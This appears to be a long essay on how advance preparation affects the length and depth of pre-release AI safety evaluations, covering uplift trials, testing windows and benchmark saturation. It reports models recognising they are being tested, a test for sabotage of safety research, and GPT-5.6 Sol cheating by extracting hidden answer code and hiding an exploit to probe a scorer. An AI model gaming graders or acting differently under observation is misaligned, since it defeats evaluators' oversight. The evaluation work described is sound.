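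Evaluators should report how hard they tried to elicit the model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation setup describes only a test configuration. The Forum suggests adding a safety margin or treating results as valid for a limited time, because users often find better elicitation techniques soon after a release.

### Running the tests

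Automated tests need little staff time once the setup is fixed. Their speed depends on computing power and on how many requests the developer allows. The hacking test in the earlier example, with 40 tasks, five attempts per task and up to 20 million tokens per attempt, could use 4 billion tokens. With a limit of one million tokens a minute, the full test would take nearly three days, or nearly six if two testers shared the limit equally.

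A higher limit helps only up to a point, because a model writes one token after another. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt in which the model writes 5 million tokens takes about 14 hours, no matter how many other attempts run at the same time. An agent that splits the job among subagents may finish sooner.

Evaluators sometimes spread out runs to reduce variation caused by when the tests run. Anthropic, for example, ran each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks 15 times, in three batches at different times. Cutting repetitions saves time but makes the result less certain.

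Better access can make up for some lost runs. Charnock and colleagues point out that if evaluators can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next tokens, they can estimate some behaviours directly instead of sampling many answers. Developers are wary of granting this access because the same information can help someone work out details of the model's design.

### Experts without a script

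When experts probe a model, their next question depends on its last answer, so they can't write the whole conversation in advance. In the AI Security Institute's scenario-based probing, experts check how well the model helps with defined steps, such as those of a particular crime. In the Institute's goal-based probing, they start from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets.

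Evaluators can choose scenarios, write the goals and book the experts before they have access to the model. The institute said it usually tests each scenario only once, because the work takes so much of the experts' time. Evaluators can find a serious problem in a single attempt, but they learn little about how often it occurs. More experts can cover more scenarios in the same number of days, if evaluators can find people with the right knowledge and security clearance.

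Language models can now do part of this work. Anthropic had 20 AI agents investigate Opus 4.6 in parallel, pooled their findings and asked a model for 20 new directions to explore. It repeated this about 50 times, for a total of roughly 1,000 investigations. They clarified several kinds of failure, though none of the findings broadly contradicted the company's other results. The rounds still had to run one after another, but nobody had to wait for an expert to be available.

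For biological risks, Anthropic still used more than a dozen human experts. Because their work took longer than the automated tests, they probed an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic then compared the two versions' scores on the automated tests and concluded that the earlier one had similar risk-relevant abilities.

### An eight-week trial with novices

Uplift studies are the slowest kind of testing because they measure people as well as the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, while the other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

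Participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. As a precaution, the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that fell just short of significance. A later analysis of all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

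The trial's result is weak evidence that the models were harmless. Based on pilot simulations, the researchers had expected 18.8 percent of people without AI and 40.4 percent of people with it to complete the core tasks. But so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A larger pilot without AI could have shown how hard the tasks were, and it wouldn't have needed a new model.

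The 39 four-hour sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. An evaluator planning a similar trial of a new model could divide the work as follows.

| Stage of the trial | Can it happen before the new model arrives? |
|---|---|
| Design, ethics approval, registration and pilot simulations | Yes |
| Recruitment, laboratory setup and safety training | Yes, if participants can start when the model arrives |
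| Four hours of general training in using chatbots | Yes |
| Random assignment to groups | Yes |
| 39 laboratory sessions | No, and the control group should work at the same time |
| Testing participants' samples | No |
| Writing the analysis code | Yes |
| Analysing the results | No |

Even after thorough preparation, 39 working days of work would remain, almost twice the 20 business days in the EU Code. Recruiting more people would make the result more precise but wouldn't shorten the trial much, because some procedures took several days for each participant.

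New models also became available during the trial, and Hong and colleagues gave the AI group GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The trial measured help from a changing set of models, so it can't isolate the effect of either new model. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session and about two weeks after the release of Opus 4.6.

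The participants also had trouble with elicitation. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The researchers suggest that four hours of training may not have been enough. The trial measured what beginners got out of the models in 2025, and practised users might have got more.

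Studies that collect only written answers are much quicker. Anthropic gave 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology up to 20 hours over three days to plan new biological workflows. Those who used a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Written plans also don't test the practical skills that the laboratory trial did.

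In another Anthropic trial, experts writing a detailed laboratory protocol made an average of 6.6 critical errors with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the Opus 4.6 groups had three, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the model. Anthropic could have set the number of days long before it had either model. Like the expert probing, these trials used an earlier version of Opus 4.6, because even a three-day study takes longer to organise and grade than an automated test.

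### Reading, checking and comparing notes

Evaluators also have to read what the model did. An average score can hide the difference between a model that rarely does something very harmful and one that often does something slightly wrong. In an exercise with deliberately misaligned models, Anthropic needed human reviewers to tell some of the dangerous models from ones that were merely unreliable.

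Evaluators can rarely read every transcript. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 covered about 2,400 investigations. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. More readers would speed this up, and a language model can pick out suspicious cases, but someone still has to check a sample of the cases it passes over. Evaluators can use transcripts from older models to train the readers and agree on what to look for.

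Some quality checks also have to wait for results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains that reviewers can find flaws in a test's design on paper, but errors in the software may appear only when the test runs. Repeating a test can reveal these errors and show whether small changes in wording or settings alter the score. Because repetition takes time and computing power, assessors usually concentrate repeat runs on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Evaluators can reserve both in advance, but they can't know beforehand which results will need repeating.

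The AI Security Institute wants regular technical discussions with the developer before and during testing. Early on, the developer can describe the elicitation methods that worked in its own tests. Once results arrive, the two sides can compare scores. A large difference may mean that one of them has a broken test or a worse setup. Charnock and colleagues note that, for GPT-5, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. A yes-or-no statement like this is less useful than seeing the results because it doesn't help anyone find the cause of a difference.

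These discussions depend on people at the developer who know the model well and are probably also preparing its launch. Evaluators can arrange regular meetings in advance, which should at least reduce the time they spend waiting for replies.

### When the model creates the need for a new test

Apollo Research ran preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and decided from the results not to give a formal assessment. It found no severe misalignment, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo asked readers not to treat its tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

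UK AISI had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6 and could report results because it had a set of tasks ready. The tasks tested a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and UK AISI could compare the results with those of two earlier models. It found no sabotage. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, but when asked, it was better than its predecessors at telling simulations from real use. UK AISI warned that this made its findings harder to interpret too.

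Apollo could have prepared for part of this problem by developing methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out four months before Apollo received Opus 4.6. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo had already raised a similar concern about Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. It would still have needed Opus 4.6 to find out which details of a test made that model suspicious, and whether removing them changed its behaviour.

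Unexpected behaviour is slow to investigate because evaluators have to see it, work out what might explain it, build a test that separates the explanations, run it and interpret the results, in that order. Charnock and colleagues write that three weeks or less is usually too short for this. Evaluators with flexible test environments can skip some of the building, but they can't choose the right experiment until they have seen the behaviour.

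Some behaviors that surprise testers in a new model were already present in earlier ones. In a small pilot, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 operate a computer through its graphical interface and found that it sometimes helped with harmful requests in ways that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same pilot. If Anthropic had tried this with Opus 4.5 before releasing that model, it could have had a full test ready for Opus 4.6.

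## How much advance preparation shortens the testing window

Preparation saves the most time when building the tests takes much longer than running them. Evaluators can estimate the saving by comparing two schedules for the same assessment, one with all the work starting when the model arrives and one with the preparation already finished.

### An illustrative assessment in working days

The durations below are illustrative. The durations for work with the model roughly match the published figures for a thorough assessment, and the others are round numbers.

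| Step | Days | Can start when |
|---|---|---|
| Build test environments | 60 | The project begins |
| Write questions | 50 | The project begins |
| Collect human baselines | 30 | The environments are ready |
| Write the protocol | 15 | The baselines and questions are ready |
| Connect the model | 2 | The model has arrived and the protocol is ready |
| Elicitation | 5 | The connection works |
| Run the tests | 3 | Elicitation is finished |
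| Expert probing | 10 | The connection works |
| Check the results | 5 | The runs and the probing are finished |
| Write the report | 3 | The checks are finished |

Before the model arrives, the longest sequence of tasks is the environments (60 days), the baselines (30 days) and the protocol (15 days), for a total of 105 days. The question writers work at the same time and have 40 days of slack. Once the model arrives, staff connect it in 2 days. Elicitation and the test runs then take 8 days, but the experts, who work in parallel, need 10, so the checks start only when the experts finish. The checks take 5 days and the report takes 3, so the work after the model arrives takes 2 + 10 + 5 + 3 = 20 days.

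An evaluator who starts everything on the day the model arrives therefore needs 125 working days, or 25 weeks. One who has prepared needs 20 days, which is 84 percent fewer. The prepared evaluator still has to do the other 105 days of work, starting almost five months before the model arrives and usually without knowing when that will be.

The comparison slightly overstates the savings, because an unprepared evaluator could connect the model and let the experts probe it while engineers were still building the environments. That would cut the unprepared total to 121 days, and preparation would then save 83 percent of that time.

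### Where further preparation stops helping

Hiring more engineers to build the environments in 30 days instead of 60 would let an unprepared evaluator finish 30 days sooner. A prepared evaluator would still need 20 days because its environments would already be built. Faster test runs wouldn't help it either, since its engineers already finish two days before its experts. Booking more experts could save those two days, but saving more would also require faster elicitation or test runs.

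Suppose the decision calls for a 40-day uplift study instead of the 10 days of expert probing. The study's length in days is close to the number of laboratory sessions, 39, in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The window grows to 2 + 40 + 5 + 3 = 50 days, and the engineers have 32 days of slack.

| Assessment | Unprepared | Prepared | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 125 days | 20 days | 84% |
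| Environments built in half the time | 95 days | 20 days | 79% |
| Uplift study in place of expert probing | 155 days | 50 days | 68% |

The percentage is a poor measure of how well an evaluator has prepared. It falls in the second row only because the unprepared evaluator got faster.

In general, if the longest chain of work before access takes P days and the longest chain that needs the model takes D days, preparation shortens the window from P + D to D, but no further. No testing period in the public record reaches the 20 days in this example, so even a fully prepared evaluator would have had to leave something out. In three days, it could connect the model and run tests for one day with an untuned setup, but it would have no time for checks or a report. Real testers need less time when they ask a narrower question, as UK AISI did in its three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

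### When a prepared test fails

All of this assumes that the prepared tests work. Suppose instead that on day 10, when the runs finish, staff find that the environments are useless, perhaps because the model solved every task. New environments take 60 days to build and 3 to run, and staff need another 8 to check and report the results. The window is then 10 + 60 + 3 + 8 = 81 days. If there is a 20 percent chance of this, the expected window is

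0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 81 = 32.2 days

This leaves out new human baselines. If people had to spend 30 days on the new tasks while the model ran them, the window would be 108 days in the bad case and 37.6 days on average.

Each ten percentage points of risk that the environments fail adds 6.1 days to the expected window, so spending more on environments can still shorten it if they become less likely to fail. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent reduces the expected window to 26.1 days. Adding a spare set of environments with the same 20 percent risk would reduce it to 22.4 days if the two sets failed independently. Often they wouldn't fail independently, because a model far better than expected could make both sets too easy.

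The length of the window also depends heavily on whether staff can repair the old environments. A five-day repair would give a window of 26 days instead of 81. Finding the fault sooner would help much less, because if staff discovered on day 3 that they needed new environments, they would still finish on day 74.

The 32-day average is useful for comparing plans, but each assessment in this example takes either 20 or 81 days. Few developers would hold back a release for an extra three months because an outsider's test had failed, so the evaluator would more likely report on day 20 with results from the questions and the expert probing but none from the environments. In practice, a failed test would then leave a gap in the evidence, which comparing plans only by expected length would not reveal.

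### Studies that waited for a pandemic

No published study has measured how much time preparation saves in AI safety evaluation. The AI Security Institute doesn't compare assessments it prepared for in advance with one that started from nothing. The nearest evidence comes from pandemic research, where scientists also have to study something new at short notice, before a deadline they don't control.

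In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, British funders commissioned studies quickly, but some finished too late to have much effect on treatment. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) contrasts these with a study funded in 2008, which came out within weeks of the country's first two cases. Starting late could also leave a trial short of patients. *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) cites a steroid trial that began two to three weeks after the peak of the 2009 pandemic and recruited 26 of the 438 patients it needed.

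In 2012, the National Institute for Health Research, a British public funder, paid for a set of studies to be prepared before a pandemic. Researchers obtained permissions, arranged how they would collect data and ran pilots where useful, then left the studies dormant until a pandemic came. Simpson, Thomas and colleagues report in *The United Kingdom hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (2020) that eight of the nine studies started work on COVID-19. The nine include one that the 2019 list of dormant studies left out, a clinical protocol from the international research consortium ISARIC. Without it, seven of eight started.

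The table covers six of the nine. The ISARIC start date comes from *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug use and outcomes of COVID-19*. The dates for the triage study come from *Derivation and validation of a clinical severity score for acutely ill adults* and *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*.

| Study | Ready beforehand | Start in 2020 | What researchers had to change |
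|---|---|---|---|
| Data and samples from hospital patients (ISARIC) | Protocol from 2009, ethical approval | 17 January; over 3,250 patients by 31 March | No changes reported |
| Survey of public behaviour (FluTEST) | Tested survey questions | First of the portfolio to start, by the 2020 letter's account | Nothing substantial |
| Infection in pregnancy (UKOSS) | National reporting system | Under way by spring | Only the infection recorded |
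| Emergency triage (PAINTED) | Ethical approval from June 2012, pilot | 26 March | Covered all pandemic respiratory infections and added ambulance and telephone services |
| Effects of vaccines and drugs (EAVE) | Linked health records | Still seeking amended permissions in spring | More patients, new kinds of records |
| Blood samples from the public (PIPS) | Extra questions and samples in a national health survey | Did not start | The survey had stopped its fieldwork |

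The studies whose methods hardly depended on the disease needed the fewest changes. In the pregnancy study, hospitals could report COVID-19 through the same system as influenza. The triage team had to widen its study and get approval again. It began adapting the study in February and received approval on 23 March, three to seven weeks later. But it started recruiting within three days of approval, and by 28 May it had 22,485 patients from 70 emergency departments. Researchers starting from scratch would also have had to design the study, find funding and sign up hospitals.

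The blood sample study was well prepared, but it failed because social distancing stopped the fieldwork for the national survey it relied on. Its planners had recognised this risk in 2019, when Simpson and colleagues wrote that the study depended on the survey continuing through a pandemic.

### Rehearsing a dormant trial

The best record of how long it takes to activate a dormant study comes from ASAP, a trial of steroids for people hospitalised with pandemic influenza. The funder issued its call in 2011, and the team aimed to finish setting up by the end of 2013, according to *Randomised trials during a public health crisis, such as pandemic flu* (Whitham, Brittain and colleagues, 2013). By 2015 the trial had approvals for 40 sites. Its targets were to recruit a first patient within four weeks of activation and 2,200 patients within about six weeks, according to *Conducting a randomised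 trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015).

In September 2015, Lim and colleagues rehearsed the start of the trial at one hospital, with a junior doctor volunteering as the patient. They ordered the trial drug on the first day, and it reached the manufacturing unit three days later. It took another 25 days to pass quality checks and reach the hospital. The person who had to approve it was away without cover, and on returning questioned whether the bottle protected the drug enough from light. The volunteer arrived on day 30, and research nurses had the drug dispensed within 23 minutes. Lim and colleagues describe this as recruitment within four weeks, but by their own dates only the drug arrived in that time.

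After two or more years of preparation, the approvals no longer determined how soon the trial could start, but the drug supply still did. The rehearsal also exposed a fault that could have spoiled the results. The order of the drug packs in each carton determined who got steroids and who got a placebo, but the stock system required pharmacists to take the packs out and log them one by one, which could change the order. The rehearsal cost about £1,995. An AI evaluator could rehearse in the same way with a public model and a colleague who plays the developer, preferably answering slowly.

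### Nine days from protocol to patient

ASAP never ran as planned. Its steroid arm became part of RECOVERY, a much larger British trial of several COVID-19 treatments. Martin Landray, one of RECOVERY's leaders, said in The BMJ's *RECOVERY trial* that the first patient enrolled nine days after the team wrote the protocol. The Nuffield Department of Medicine's *Drug Trials* gives the same interval, from 10 to 19 March 2020. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) says drafting began on 9 March, which makes the interval ten days. The team submitted the protocol on 13 March, so approval and the rest of the setup took six days.

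RECOVERY is an awkward example of the benefits of advance preparation because it had no approved protocol ready. It did have two experienced trial units, a national network of research staff in hospitals, and drugs that doctors already knew to be safe. Oxford Population Health also credits the trial's simple design, with a two-page information sheet for patients, and fast decisions by regulators after Britain's chief medical officers had made the trial a national priority. Three developers built the main computer systems in 72 hours and mostly finished testing them within a week, which normally takes months. The staff worked around the clock, a pace that one of the trial's leaders called unsustainable.

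The researchers also had to change much of what ASAP had prepared. ASAP would have compared steroids with a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing who got which, and counted deaths and admissions to intensive care. RECOVERY openly compared several drugs with usual care, assigned patients to treatments through a website and mainly counted deaths within 28 days. Because it had no placebo, it didn't need the specially packed cartons that had delayed the rehearsal.

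Enrolling and following patients took most of the time. RECOVERY stopped recruiting for the steroid comparison on 8 June and announced preliminary results eight days later, 89 days after the first patient enrolled and 99 days after drafting of the protocol began. A protocol approved years earlier could have saved at most ten of those 99 days, apart from any gain from having more hospitals ready at the start, so the trial was already at or near its minimum length.

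This evidence supports preparation less directly than the success of the dormant studies suggests, because regulators and funders also treated the work as urgent during the pandemic. Nobody can tell how much of the speed in 2020 came from preparation and how much from that urgency, which an outside AI evaluator can't count on. RECOVERY also suggests that experienced staff and working systems can matter more than a finished plan, because people can adapt them when the plan doesn't fit. That may be less true in AI evaluation, where building and checking tasks is the slowest part of preparation.

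### Does preparation invite shorter windows?

If testers can finish sooner, developers may simply give them less time. The objection rests on four premises:

- Developers want testing windows to be short.
- They can see that prepared testers produce results quickly.
- They decide how long a window to grant mainly by how long testers need.
- Testers have to accept what they are offered.

If all four hold, preparation saves the developer time and leaves the testing as shallow as before.

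Developers have reasons to want short testing windows, since long ones tie up staff and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues also give a less self-interested reason: a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that early testers assess something different from what ships.

Developers may also notice how fast testers work. The UK institute has been open about preparing in advance, and it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the model's announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is quick reporting, but it doesn't show how long the testing took. Testers also have a well-documented weak bargaining position, because companies grant access voluntarily.

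The objection's weak premise is the one about how developers set windows. The institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, which fits the objection. But CAISI had a one-week window for Opus 4.5, according to miclchen, and again spent a week on Opus 4.6. If Anthropic were cutting windows because prepared testers are fast, CAISI's window should have shrunk too, unless CAISI prepares much less than its British counterpart. METR also had only six days with o1-preview in 2024, before most of the cases on record.

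The institute got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A tester's speed could justify offering three days of access instead of eight, but hardly none. Ticong points out that testing after release can still find problems, but that the institute then misses the period before launch when the developer can change the safeguards.

Competition and release schedules explain the short windows at least as well as advance preparation does, and would apply even if testers didn't prepare. The record isn't enough to determine whether preparation shortened the windows, because it includes no window for the UK institute from before it began preparing in advance, and no similar tester that deliberately didn't prepare.

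Defenders of preparation reply that unprepared testers would have learned less in the same time, which is hard to dispute when the window has a fixed length. In the illustrative assessment, an unprepared evaluator with three days would have completed a twentieth of the work on its environments and had no results from them. UK AISI's results on Opus 4.6 also depended on its tasks being ready.

The reply is less convincing if preparation shortens the window. With 20 days, an unprepared evaluator could still connect the model, have experts probe it for 10 days, check what they found and write a report. A prepared evaluator with three days would get one day of untuned test runs, and might well learn less. So if preparation had caused the fall from 20 days to 3, testers could be better off without it. But there is little evidence of an effect that large, and a tester who stopped preparing would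 lose a great deal immediately in the hope that developers would respond with more time.

Testers can reduce the risk without giving up preparation by publishing, before access begins, how many days each conclusion needs with all the preparation done and which conclusions they will drop if they get fewer days. This would also help if a developer argued that prepared testers don't need the EU Code's 20 business days, since those days include time for designing and debugging tests. In the illustrative assessment, the work that needs the model takes all 20 days.

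## How prepared tests go stale

A prepared test saves time only if it still works when the new model arrives. Its useful life, from completion until it no longer informs a release decision, can be very short. On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) released an enlarged set of software tasks, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated".

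### Five causes and their signs

Useful lives end in five main ways, and evaluators can watch for a sign of each.

| Cause | What happens | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Models score so high that the test no longer separates them or rules anything out | The best models score near the top, and chance could explain the differences between them |
| Contamination | Questions or answers are in the model's training data or within its reach during the test | The model does clearly worse on new tasks of the same difficulty |
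| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises the test and may behave differently | It mentions being tested, or its behaviour changes when the setting looks more realistic |
| Outdated tools or interfaces | The test software no longer suits current models | The same model's score changes a lot when only the software changes |
| Risk scenario overtaken by events | The test answers a question that no longer matters much to the decision | Real incidents involve behaviour the test doesn't measure |

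A test can stop being useful for one decision but remain useful for another. GPT-6 Astra scored 56 percent on SecureBio's virology questions, which leaves plenty of room to tell better models from worse ones. But OpenAI set its threshold at 31 percent, so it will probably never be able to use the test to clear a model as capable as Astra.

Old tests also stay useful for longer with weaker models. In July 2026, AISI reported that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A hacking test that has become too easy for the best closed models may therefore stay useful for open-weight models for several more months.

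### What a saturated test can still show

In the earlier example of a hacking test, a model that solved 14 or fewer of the 40 tasks counted as lacking the capability. Suppose every new model now solves at least 38. The test can still show that a model can break into networks like the ones in the tasks, but no new model scores low enough to count as lacking that ability. The test also can't show whether a model could break into better defended networks, because none of its tasks are that hard.

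Developers often want a test to reassure them that a model is safe. A low score can do that, but low scores become less common as models improve. If the tasks are only easy stand-ins for the dangerous activity, as multiple-choice questions are for laboratory work, a high score is weak evidence of danger, so the evaluator learns little from it.

### FrontierMath, from 5 to 98 percent

The best-documented recent case is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part is called Tier 4. The test doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but Epoch has recorded its problems and scores unusually well.

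When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. OpenAI calls the tier saturated in *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch agrees.

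The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two problems, one of them in the grader. In June, Epoch released a revision of the whole collection. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that relays Epoch's findings, the revision corrected 135 problems and removed twelve. Scores rose across models while the rankings stayed similar, which suggests that the old version had marked correct answers as wrong. Claude Fable 5 then led Tier 4 with roughly 88 percent. The corrections therefore probably account for part of the jump from 38 to 88 percent, and the old version had been closer to saturation than its scores suggested.

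The revised Tier 4 is also small, so the few problems that strong models still miss do little to show which model is better. The tier has 43 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. Epoch bases the main scores on the private problems, so 97.6 percent would be 40 out of 41 and 88 percent would be 36. If chance affects the two results independently, the four-problem gap is about 1.7 standard errors, too small to be sure that Astra is better.

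### Sixty benchmarks at once

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically alike and close to the highest score anyone has observed. If the top models are alike but have probably not reached the ceiling, they call it stagnated, because better models may still pull apart on it later. They measure how tightly the top models cluster with the index

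S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index approaches 1 as the difference shrinks relative to chance variation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 54.5 percent of those more than five years old were, compared with 42.9 percent of those released in the past two years, but the trend was not statistically significant. The second figure is more worrying for evaluators, because it means that more than two in five recent tests had already lost most of their power to separate the best models. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and so were expert-made ones, though age makes the comparison for expert-made ones less certain.

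The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on a test with 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 92. The index is 0.86 (highly saturated) if the calculation uses √400, or 20 questions, and 0.05 (barely saturated) if it uses all 400. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3 percent stayed in the same category. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than their estimate of how many are saturated. The study also measures saturation at only one point in time, so it doesn't show how long any one test stays useful.

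### Simulated company networks

The UK institute's hacking tests are closer to what evaluators need before a release. Even its hardest flag-finding tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many computers. The institute therefore commissioned two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for an AI agent to attack. It thanked the security company SpecterOps for designing and building them, according to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

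The first range, "The Last Ones", is a company network where the attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The second, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and ends in an attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. No one defends either network, and the agent starts with a foothold inside.

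The institute first published results from the ranges in February or March 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on that range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

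Even that result was out of date a month later. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but the completion of Cooling Tower was new. The developer hadn't released a new model in between, so evaluators who watch only for releases can miss when a test stops ruling out a capability.

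The ranges can still measure how reliably and cheaply a model completes them. But the institute expects that undefended networks will no longer distinguish between the most capable models, and it is building harder ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

### The top of METR's scale

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses a 50 percent success rate. If the model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, it has too few failures to show where the curve falls.

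The institute's own narrow hacking tasks, which test single skills, have a similar problem. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Even if these six were a random sample of all such tasks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61 percent, and it would not set an upper limit on the length of task the model could handle.

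METR reached the limit within weeks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours on the enlarged set. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, Cotra considered this guess much too conservative, because METR already estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

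Near the limit, small decisions by the evaluator matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent but affected older ones less. The correction probably explains most of the difference between Cotra's figure and the 14.5 hours that METR first reported for Opus 4.6.

Cheating had an even larger effect on the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides the estimates of 11 hours and more than 270 hours, METR calculated a third by discarding every attempt in which the model had cheated, which left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The third estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

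The table gives the time from a test's completion, or from the earliest dated result where the completion date is not public.

| Test | Start of the period | First best score | Latest score | Months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% on the revised version (September 2026) | 14 | QbitAI |
| UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks | April 2025 | 0% before this date | 73% (April 2026) | 12 | AISI |
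| The Last Ones | February or March 2026 | 16 of 32 steps on average (Claude Opus 4.6) | All 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts (May 2026) | 2 to 3 | AISI, AISI |
| Cooling Tower | February or March 2026 | No completions | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts (May 2026) | 2 to 3 | AISI |
| METR's enlarged task set | January 2026 | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 11 to over 270 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026) | 5 | METR, METR |

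The months for the two ranges are minimums, because the institute built and used them before it published anything about them.

Evaluators can make a test last longer by restricting the model. On its narrow hacking tasks, the UK institute gives models a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. On the ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. The lower limit makes sense for comparing models over time, but a release decision concerns what an attacker could do, and an attacker can use more tokens.

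### After the automated tests for Claude Opus 4.6

By the time Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, its automated tests could no longer rule this out. On one test, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic had to rely mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 people.

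The survey is reasonable to consult because it has no top score and the staff had used the model on real projects, which are longer and messier than any test task. But 16 people is a small group, they work for the company that wants to launch the model, and each has to imagine how much scaffolding could improve it. Another company would also find it hard to repeat the survey closely enough to compare results.

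### How answers reach the model

The simplest way for a test to become contaminated is through publication. Developers collect enormous amounts of text and code from the internet for training data, which may include the published test and forum posts that discuss its answers.

A test can also leak while someone is running it. An outside evaluator usually sends questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep them and later train on them. Sometimes the developer already has the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20.

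The model may also find the answer during the test, even if the tasks were kept secret from developers. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to one task. In another task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the scoring program would check.

Three precautions are common, and each protects against only part of the problem:

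- Private test sets keep questions off the internet, but the people who run the tests may still leak them, and developers can train on similar tasks without seeing the originals.
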